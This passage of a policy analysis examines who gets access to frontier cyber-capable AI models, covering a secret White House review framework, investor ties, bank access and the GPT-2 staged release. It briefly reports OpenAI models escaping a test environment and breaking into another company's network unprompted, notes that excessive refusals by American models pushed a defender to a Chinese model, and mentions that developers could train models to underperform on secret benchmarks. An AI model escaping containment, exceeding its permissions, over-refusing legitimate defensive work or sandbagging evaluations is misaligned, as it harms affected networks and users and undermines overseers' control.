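Three days after the launch, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Gold Eagle would also require explicit government approval of the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. A White House official denied this, saying that participation was voluntary and that the government did not approve releases of AI models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises both the report and the denial.

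Both accounts could be accurate. Approving a list of early users is not the same as approving a release, and the order provides for choosing partners jointly. It is also unclear how voluntary cooperation can be for a company that has just watched the government switch off a competitor's best models. RUSI points out that what companies offer voluntarily can also be commanded. The real disagreement is over whether a developer could go ahead with a partner that officials did not want. CNBC's sources imply that it could not, while the official's reported denial concerned releases and did not mention partner lists.

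Anthropic's October rules give some support to CNBC's account, because the government takes part in each review for Specialized Access, the tier for authorised attacks on critical systems. That role is much smaller than approving every partner, and easier to defend on security grounds.

### A framework that few companies have seen

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August, White House staff went over it with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies in the process would get the details, and that those without an invitation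 knew nothing of the contents.

Outsiders know about the framework mainly through people close to those meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it applies to closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. One source said that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of officials, rather than a single agency, then reviews it. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited use of it.

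These terms burden the large developers. Thirty days is a long time when new models appear every few weeks, and it is worse for a developer to lose the use of its own best model for part of that time. Because the review slows the leading companies down, if the framework protects anyone from competition, it does so through the partner list and knowledge of how the rules work.

Companies wanted to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested in September that trusted-partner membership might be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

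Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Eight days later 28 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to publish the framework. Gold (2026) notes in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity signed alongside consumer groups such as Public Citizen.

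The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts of the framework for national security. It argues that a framework shared only with the largest companies could influence market structure, allow regulatory capture and entrench the biggest laboratories' models. It gives no example of a smaller company that has lost business this way, though such an example would be very hard to find while the partner list is secret.

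Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government answered the lawsuit on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, and claiming that it could not release any part of them. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal material such as agencies' deliberations.

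Protect Democracy had argued in September that the order classifies only the benchmark and that officials had already disclosed the framework to private companies. The exemption for internal material seems poorly suited to finished rules that officials have reviewed with outsiders, if that is what the seven pages contain. The claim that the pages are classified is harder to judge without reading them. Some passages may well describe how the NSA tests a model, but it is unlikely that every sentence does.

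After the government finished the framework in August, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in late September. On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the task force's interest in requiring developers to report incidents. The force's remit also includes standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One of its three vice chairs is the chairman of the FTC, which enforces competition law.

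On 3 December officials met the six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller developers were again absent. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. These commitments may make the models safer, but they don't address who gets early access.

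### Can officials choose better than a company?

Officials know things that Anthropic does not. The NSA may know which flaws a foreign government is already using, or which utility an attacker has been probing, and either fact could change who most needs a model. If several developers submit models, the government would also be best placed to judge marginal risk, because it could compare them and see whether a competitor's unreleased model already did the same thing, which a developer can only guess.

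By then there was plenty of danger to assess. In July OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. The five senators cite this incident and write that the government cannot be passive, although most of their letter criticises how it had acted. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for frightening everyone about Mythos, but conceded that there was "some truth" in the warnings about its cyber capabilities.

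But the government has interests of its own. It is a customer, and three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government might also become an owner. Trump has floated the idea of taking a government stake in leading AI companies, and the government acquired 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. If it held shares in a developer, it would then have a product to protect.

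Political favour is the more immediate worry. Before the June directive, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) cites the administration's record of retaliation against AI companies as a reason not to trust it with secret rules.

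Retaliation probably doesn't fully explain the administration's actions in June. Two weeks after its directive to Anthropic, it also limited OpenAI, with which it got on better, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic fairly quickly. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply but only made a request of OpenAI. However, Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 Sol was not, so an even-handed official might have done the same. Published criteria would let outsiders compare the two decisions against a common standard. Without them, neither a company that suspects it has been punished nor officials who acted fairly can prove their case.

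RUSI adds that each developer negotiates alone. A company that the Pentagon has just called a risk is in a weak position to refuse a "voluntary" request, while a competitor on good terms with officials may be asked for less.

The White House has defended keeping parts of the evaluation confidential, according to TechRadar. The case for keeping the benchmark secret is strong, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid being covered, and an attacker could learn which techniques the government fears most. The case for hiding partners' names is also reasonable, since Glasswing's members worried that attackers would target them. Neither argument justifies hiding the conditions for becoming a partner or how a rejected company can appeal. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework to bank regulation, where auditors outside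 the banks need to know how regulators define a violation.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Gold reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source AI companies out of its discussions. A small developer with a closed model may not know whether its next model will count as state of the art, or whether to plan for a month's delay before launch. The order allows it to ask the government, but a company that took part in the August discussions already knows whom to ask and what kind of answer to expect.

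The framework seems to omit open-weight models. Nolan describes one view that this could help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, and an opposite view that it could hurt them, if customers come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

The omission appears to benefit open-weight developers by raising their rivals' costs, in Salop and Scheffman's terms, since the review adds cost and delay only for closed developers. But it could hurt them if buyers treat a completed review as a seal of approval. A hospital or federal agency that bought only reviewed models would shut out every developer that cannot get a review, however safe its product. The reported contents include no such purchasing rule, so this is currently a risk and not an established harm. Even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model.

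The omission is also hard to explain on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so testing before release would be most useful for these models. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton himself has warned that such models can serve "nefarious" purposes once released. One possible reason for leaving them out is that many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review.

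Those companies also affect how well the restrictions work. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark is weak evidence of hacking ability. But if a foreign model also comes close at hacking, restricting an American model gives its approved users less of an advantage and the public less protection.

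### What allies lost

The June directive did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. A security engineer at a British hospital lost access on the same terms as someone working for a hostile intelligence service. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic was extending Mythos Preview to organisations in more than 15 countries. Ten days later, the directive barred foreign nationals from the model's successor.

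The August framework may not have fixed this. Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond. The senators asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting access for allied users. They also asked about its criteria, its legal authority and a company's right to appeal. Leaving allies out harms security, because they run much of the same software and could find flaws in it that Americans would also want fixed.

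RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with European law. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and bring in independent experts, all under published articles of the AI Act that a company can read before it builds anything. The European rules still leave a gap, because the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it.

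Allies that cannot rely on American models may turn to models from other countries. The senators report that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. They also say the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American models refused too many of its requests. The developers' own safeguards caused those refusals, not a government partner list, but the effect on a defender in an emergency is much the same.

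RUSI also points to new European and British plans for home-grown AI. The European Commission's package is too large to have begun as a reaction to a directive only days old, but the directive gave the package's supporters a very good example to cite.

### The FRONTIER Act and civilian control

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. When OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, she objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got it, without a law or a process. In August she argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency where people can see and question it, not in the national security apparatus.

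Civilian control alone would not guarantee that. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. The June directive also came from the Commerce Department. A civilian regulator can fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, as Stigler argued about industries in general.

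Congress could do more by statute. It could require the agency to publish its criteria, give reasons for a refusal and hear appeals. A rejected company could then go to court, which the executive order does not allow. The NSA could continue to run the classified tests and pass the results to civilian officials, who could then make the decision without losing access to the intelligence. The five senators also want a statute, partly because customers and allies can plan around a published rule.

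Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, called the administration's approach a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A formal regime under the FRONTIER Act might well be slower than the current arrangement, and a small developer could find its paperwork expensive. Under a voluntary framework, however, a major developer can decline to take part, a weakness the Congressional Research Service also identifies. The government then has to choose between doing nothing and issuing another export directive.

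## Cloud companies, investors and banks as owners, sellers and early users

By late 2026, at least five of the eleven outside organisations that Anthropic had named as Glasswing launch partners were also its shareholders. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when Anthropic went public on 19 November, according to the final prospectus, as cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the two holdings were worth about $308 billion. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among seven suppliers that agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering.

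The overlap is weak evidence of favouritism, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run a large part of the world's computing and someone choosing partners purely for security would probably have picked them too. But the overlap gives these companies several ways to profit from the same model. In the table, the figures for Amazon and Google come from the final prospectus. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026), in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*, found the Microsoft spending figure in the October version, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* gives Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. All four companies were Glasswing launch partners.

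| Company | Stake in AI laboratories | Least that Anthropic must spend with it | Resells Claude | What it sells in competition with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | $110 billion by April 2036 | Yes | Nova models, cloud services |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Yes | Gemini models, cloud services, a browser |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI, and some Anthropic shares | $44.9 billion | Yes | Copilot assistants, cloud services |
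| Nvidia | $10 billion of Anthropic shares from the private sale | Not reported | Not reported | AI chips |

A small cloud company without access to Mythos Preview in April was competing with Amazon, which could use the model to find flaws in its own systems. Amazon also rents computing to Anthropic and keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud. If the small company buys Claude directly from Anthropic, Amazon still profits as a shareholder.

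### Influence without votes

Amazon could substantially raise its stake in Anthropic, to 23.6%, by exchanging all the convertible notes it bought in 2023 and 2024. These are loans that it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. Its contract limits how far it can raise its stake, but Amazon can waive the limit. Google can waive a similar limit of 14.99%, so neither limit gives outsiders much assurance.

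The shares these partners hold have no votes, so Amazon can't use its shares to vote to exclude a competitor. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the board.

A cloud company would have more leverage over Anthropic as a supplier and a seller. Anthropic owes Amazon and Google the sums in the table whether or not it uses the computing. In 2023 the three companies' cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but from January to September 2026 their share was about 44%. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, may favour their own models, and may give scarce computing to competitors in which they have also invested. Moving its work elsewhere would be slow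 and expensive. Anthropic would find it hard to refuse a request from Amazon or Google, although there is no public evidence that either asked it to keep anyone out of Glasswing.

The prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these relationships as chair of the FTC, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

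Amazon gains when Anthropic does well, but Anthropic doesn't share in the profits of Amazon's cloud business. If the small cloud company loses customers to Amazon because it lacks Mythos, Anthropic gains at most some extra sales of Claude through Amazon. Anthropic would need another reason to help Amazon this way, such as cheaper computing.

### What the FTC's staff found

Khan's inquiry covered three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. In January 2024 the FTC ordered all five companies to hand over information. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), an FTC staff report, draws on company documents up to September 2024.

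The staff found that the cloud companies received substantial equity and revenue-sharing rights in return for their investments. The laboratories had to spend much of that money on their investor's cloud services. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the laboratory, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Cloud companies could also get performance data, financial data and intellectual property related to the laboratories' models, and some agreements let the partners place engineers in each other's offices.

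Some of these rights give companies a head start even without a safety programme. A cloud company that learns early what a model can do, or has engineers working next to the people who build it, may be able to prepare before anyone draws up a list of trusted partners. Publishing the criteria for that list would not remove this advantage. The staff anonymised much of the detail, though, so a reader can't tell which company had which right, or whether the right still exists.

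The report recommends watching whether the partnerships leave other AI developers short of computing power and engineers, make it expensive for a laboratory to change cloud companies, or give cloud companies confidential information useful for building competing products. The worry about changing suppliers now looks somewhat overstated for Anthropic, which buys from Google, Amazon and Microsoft and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a competing developer. The worry about information is better supported, since Anthropic now gives investors much the same warning.

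The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, partly agreed and partly dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. The report put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's at $2.55 billion. By the share sale, Amazon's investment had grown to about $18 billion and Google's to about $33 billion.

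### When refusing a customer pays

A supplier has the most direct reason to shut out a company when the supplier sells a competing product. Anthropic is in that position in security software. Since August it has used Mythos 5 in Claude Security to scan customers' code, and some security firms that want access to Mythos would like to sell a similar service.

Refusing such a firm costs the supplier its profit on the model but wins it some extra sales of its own product. Refusal pays if

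D × m(product) > m(model)

where m is profit per unit, and D is the share of the refused firm's lost sales that the supplier captures.

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory earns 40 from the model for every scanning contract a security firm serves, and 200 from every contract it serves itself. If it refuses to sell the model to the firm, it gives up 40 for each contract the firm loses, so it profits only if it captures more than 20% of those contracts. If it captures 30%, it gains 0.30 × 200 = 60 for each lost contract, but if it captures only 15%, it gains 30 and would do better to sell the model.

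This assumes that the refused firm loses all of its contracts. If it can buy another laboratory's model and keep half of them, the first laboratory still gives up 40 on every contract but gains 60 on only half, an average of 30 per contract. Refusal is then unprofitable even when D is 30%. The formula also omits the possibility of charging more for the model. A laboratory that could raise its profit on the model from 40 to 70 would rather sell to the security firm than refuse it.

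The calculation is different for a part-owner. Suppose Google sold the competing scanning service and could decide for Anthropic whom to refuse. Because it owns 13.4% of Anthropic, Google would bear only about 5.4 of the 40 in lost profit, plus the loss of any resale fee it would have earned. Ignoring the fee, Google would profit from refusal if it captured just 3% of the lost contracts. Anthropic would want to sell, because it would bear the whole loss and gain nothing from Google's scanning service, so it matters that Google's shares have no vote.

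The formula leaves out legal risk and the effect on other customers, who may not want to depend on a supplier that could refuse them next. It also leaves out danger, so its result is the same whether the refused firm would have used the model to protect hospitals or carelessly let criminals get access to it. A profitable refusal could therefore still be stewardship, but a refusal that costs the laboratory money is better evidence that it believes in the danger.

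Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* applies similar reasoning to whole models. If one or two laboratories had a long lead, they would do best to sell their models at a high price. If several were tied, they would earn little from selling models and would have to profit from products built on them. The newsletter places OpenAI and Anthropic between these cases, with a narrow lead, and suggests that they might keep their best models to themselves and build products that competitors could not match.

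A narrow lead also seems to make refusing access less effective, because a refused company can soon buy something nearly as good elsewhere. The newsletter itself accepts that keeping models back would probably demolish the laboratories' revenue from outside developers, and it quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejecting the idea. Anthropic has also acted differently so far, selling Fable and Opus to outside companies and restricting mainly the dangerous uses. Security firms have the strongest grounds for suspicion, because the restricted uses are their business.

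### Scarce computing, copying and publicity

A laboratory may also limit access because it doesn't have enough computing capacity. Leicht's *Cut Off* points out that serving one more customer costs almost nothing with ordinary software, while a frontier model needs a lot of computing for every answer. It describes Anthropic as so short of capacity that it was looking for spare computing at competitors' data centres. Anthropic's filings support this. The company told investors that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, had at times been unable to meet demand. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

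A shortage of computing power may well have mattered in April, when Mythos Preview was new and expensive, but it explains much less of what came later. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for selected partners but sold Fable 5 to everyone, although the two shared a base model and their later versions cost the same. If computing power had been the main problem, Anthropic could have solved it by limiting everyone's usage or raising the price, without screening customers by the work they did.

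Scarcity can also make exclusion cheaper. In the scanning-contract example, refusing a security firm costs the laboratory 40. If the laboratory has more customers than it can serve, it can get the 40 back by selling the same computing to another customer. Refusing a competitor is then profitable even if D is tiny. A genuine shortage is therefore a poor defence if the companies that go without are the laboratory's competitors.

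Another commercial worry is distillation, training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Leicht cites reports that developers such as China's DeepSeek, which are six to nine months behind the leaders, have relied partly on distillation. A laboratory can't easily recover its research costs if others can copy the result within six months, so he expects stricter identity checks and more limits on access.

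That fits the absence of OpenAI and Meta from the Glasswing launch list, but not the presence of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop models and have the skill and computing power to learn from a better one. Perhaps Anthropic trusted its contracts with them more. A hospital or a small testing firm is very unlikely to train a frontier model. A laboratory worried about copying could let such organisations in while prohibiting copying, watching for suspicious patterns of use and limiting volumes. Preventing copying also has some safety benefit, since someone who copied Mythos could run the copy without Anthropic's safeguards.

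Publicity is the easiest explanation of the restriction to offer and the hardest to disprove. Anthropic got a great deal of attention by announcing a model it would not sell to everyone, and seven months later it raised $81.3 billion from the public. But the British government warned in an open letter on 15 April that its AI Security Institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had tested before, and the institute had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, which makes the restriction look less like one company's marketing trick, although OpenAI could have copied a trick that worked. Publicity is also a better explanation for the announcement than for keeping customers waiting until October.

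### What a laboratory loses by not selling

A laboratory that holds back its best model may make these gains, but it gives up sales of its most valuable product. Anthropic made more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers mostly pay by usage. Some would buy an older model instead, so the laboratory would not lose all of that revenue, but a delay of a few months would take up most of the period when a new model earns the most.

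Anthropic also needs to sell widely to meet its spending commitments. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by the end of September the company had committed about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure. Most of that money has yet to be spent, and long restrictions on access would make the obligations harder to pay. But Anthropic has less reason to keep small customers than large ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* notes that the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue over nine months. Refusing one of them would hurt Anthropic far more than losing a ten-person security firm, which would barely affect revenue and takes about as much work to vet as a larger firm.

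Competition among laboratories limits what any of them could gain from refusing customers. OpenAI cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones. Customers also switch between laboratories. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, 45% after 145% in the second, partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

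Those figures describe the general market, but penetration testers buy in a smaller one. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their strongest cyber capabilities, so lower prices don't help a firm that neither company will approve. The firm can wait for an open-weight model to catch up, but four months is a long time in security work. OpenAI's application process is therefore a more useful check on Anthropic than OpenAI's lower prices, because a firm waiting for one company's approval can apply to the other.

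### Which banks had access

Banking is a good test of these commercial explanations because Anthropic sells no banking services. If Anthropic refuses a bank access, it gains none of the customers that bank loses, so D is zero and the refusal only loses Anthropic money. The excluded bank might still lose business to a bank that has access.

By 20 April 2026, at least five very large American banks had access to Mythos. JPMorganChase was the only one Anthropic had named publicly. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that the chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had confirmed to investors that their banks had access. People familiar with the matter said that Bank of America and Citigroup had it too, and that Bank of America had been in Glasswing from the start. Some banks without access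 asked whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage, and a source expected the question to reach the Treasury.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley later led the group of banks that sold Anthropic's shares. No public evidence connects that work with their early access, and both were obvious candidates for either role. But Anthropic had published no admission criteria in April, so an excluded bank could not check whether the two were connected.

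American officials treated Mythos mainly as a threat to stability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street banks to a meeting about it and similar models. In Britain, Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey said that regulators needed to assess the threat quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026) reports the meeting and Bailey's remark. It also reports that Anthropic's regional head said on 16 April that British banks would get access within a week.

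Officials in the euro area were calmer at first. Reuters' *Deutsche Bank CEO says 'everyone' trying to access Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the European Central Bank and other supervisors asked banks whether they understood the threat and could respond, but two supervisory sources said they were not yet overly worried. Several senior European sources knew of no European bank that had the model. The next day Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for every institution to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* adds that Anthropic hoped to admit European and British banks within days or weeks, after security checks. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added in June, so it is hard to tell how many of these banks it admitted.

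Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get access, but that it was "right that access is limited for now". He had good reason to complain, because his American competitors already had the model, so his support is better evidence for a short restriction than anything JPMorganChase could have said. But Germany's largest bank could also expect to get access before most others, and a savings bank with 20 branches might have answered differently.

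Few customers choose a bank because it found more software flaws than its competitors, so the unfair advantage Nagel describes is probably smaller than among security firms. His safety argument is stronger, because banks send one another payments all day and a break-in at one can damage confidence in the rest. Starting with the largest banks made sense because their failure would do the most harm, but leaving the smaller ones exposed for long would have put the large ones at risk too.

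Smaller banks gradually got other kinds of help. Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that Fable returned to general use in July with more safeguards. From August, a bank with an Enterprise subscription could have Mythos scan its code, and from October it could apply for Defense Access. Smaller banks therefore had to wait more than four months longer than JPMorganChase for a scan, and about six months longer for direct use.

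Scanning also helps a bank only with code it owns. Many small banks rent their main systems from outside suppliers and depend on them to find and fix flaws. For these banks, a supplier's place in Glasswing may have mattered more than their own. Executive Order 14409 directed CISA to help community banks get security tools, but the order itself is not evidence that the banks received them.

Bank supervisors could protect a small bank without giving it any model. Since May, Glasswing partners have been free to share their findings with regulators, who could then warn every bank that runs the affected software. Supervisors would also need to press banks that were slow to act. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants American regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise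 banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

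## GPT-2 and open-weight models: was holding back justified?

A bank waiting for Mythos in April 2026 could not tell whether the danger would justify the wait. OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 ended years ago, so we can see how it turned out. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 and declined to release it in full. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

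The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI first published a version with 124 million and kept back the larger ones, along with the training data and code. It called this decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. The pauses gave it time to study risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

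The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought the company had handled the release badly by hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. The follow-up reports partly addressed that complaint.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside researchers. In August, it reported research from Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of the model on extremist writing and showed that they could produce propaganda for four ideologies.

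Detecting machine-written text reliably was hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought a detector in real use might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts are false alarms.

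In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This doesn't prove the delay was a mistake. Until then, OpenAI had released only the smaller versions, so it could not have seen what the public would do with the largest one. It accepted that it couldn't know about every threat, and machine-written spam is easy to mistake for spam written by people. The delay may also have prevented some misuse. However, other developers had released larger models since August, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. That is more informative, though it covers only a few months.

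The delay did little to stop well-equipped groups. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay kept out people who couldn't train a model themselves, including petty spammers but also students and small companies.

Holding back GPT-2 was reasonable in February 2019, when nobody had measured how convincing its text was or how well software could detect it. By November the case for restricting it was much weaker, because larger models were already public. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. That is a respectable reason, but it is unrelated to danger, so the last few weeks of the restriction went a little beyond stewardship.

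OpenAI also chose its own research partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors in a staged release may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Anthropic selected Glasswing's partners, who might have the same fear.

A staged release works only while the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

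### How to measure marginal risk

People who thought fears about GPT-2 were overblown pointed out that Photoshop had been producing fakes for years. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make. Both sides were arguing about marginal risk, but neither comparison measured it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for measuring a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing tools. The method counts defences as well as attacks. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies a year with existing tools. If a new model would raise that to 1,100 but also help defenders stop 70 of the attacks, its marginal risk is 30 break-ins a year.

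The method has six steps, and one of the paper's examples is the automated search for software flaws. The first step is to identify the threat, including the attackers, who in this case range from lone hackers to governments. The second is to assess the risk that already exists. Attackers had free tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it breaks, and they need to find only one usable flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. The third is to assess existing defences. Companies can run the same tools on their own code first, pay outsiders to report bugs, and build systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.

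The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to this risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. A closed model would have been easier to monitor, but its developer would still have struggled to tell a criminal looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same. The fifth step is to consider new defences. Language models had already improved a popular fuzzer, and defenders can see more of their own systems than attackers can. The last step is to state the assumptions, chiefly that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

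The method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk, because anyone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person and some of these models ran on a phone. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked had left part of the analysis incomplete. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what was already available.

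Whether a release looks justified can also depend on which earlier model it is compared with. In the Cornell study, readers gave the full GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. The version released in May had scored 6.07, so comparing the full model with that version would have shown an increase more than four times as large. A developer that always compares a model with the one just before it can find a small marginal risk every time while the total risk keeps growing.

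Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risk and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### The same example in 2026

The fourth step looks different now. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

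Doing this used to require scarce expertise. Epoch AI's finding provides evidence, missing in 2024, of what criminals could do, but it doesn't show that any of them have done it. The fifth step is still somewhat reassuring, because Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. That would help against every model, open or closed, without denying anyone access.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

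Researchers usually estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first closed model to reach an open model's score and counting the months between the two releases.

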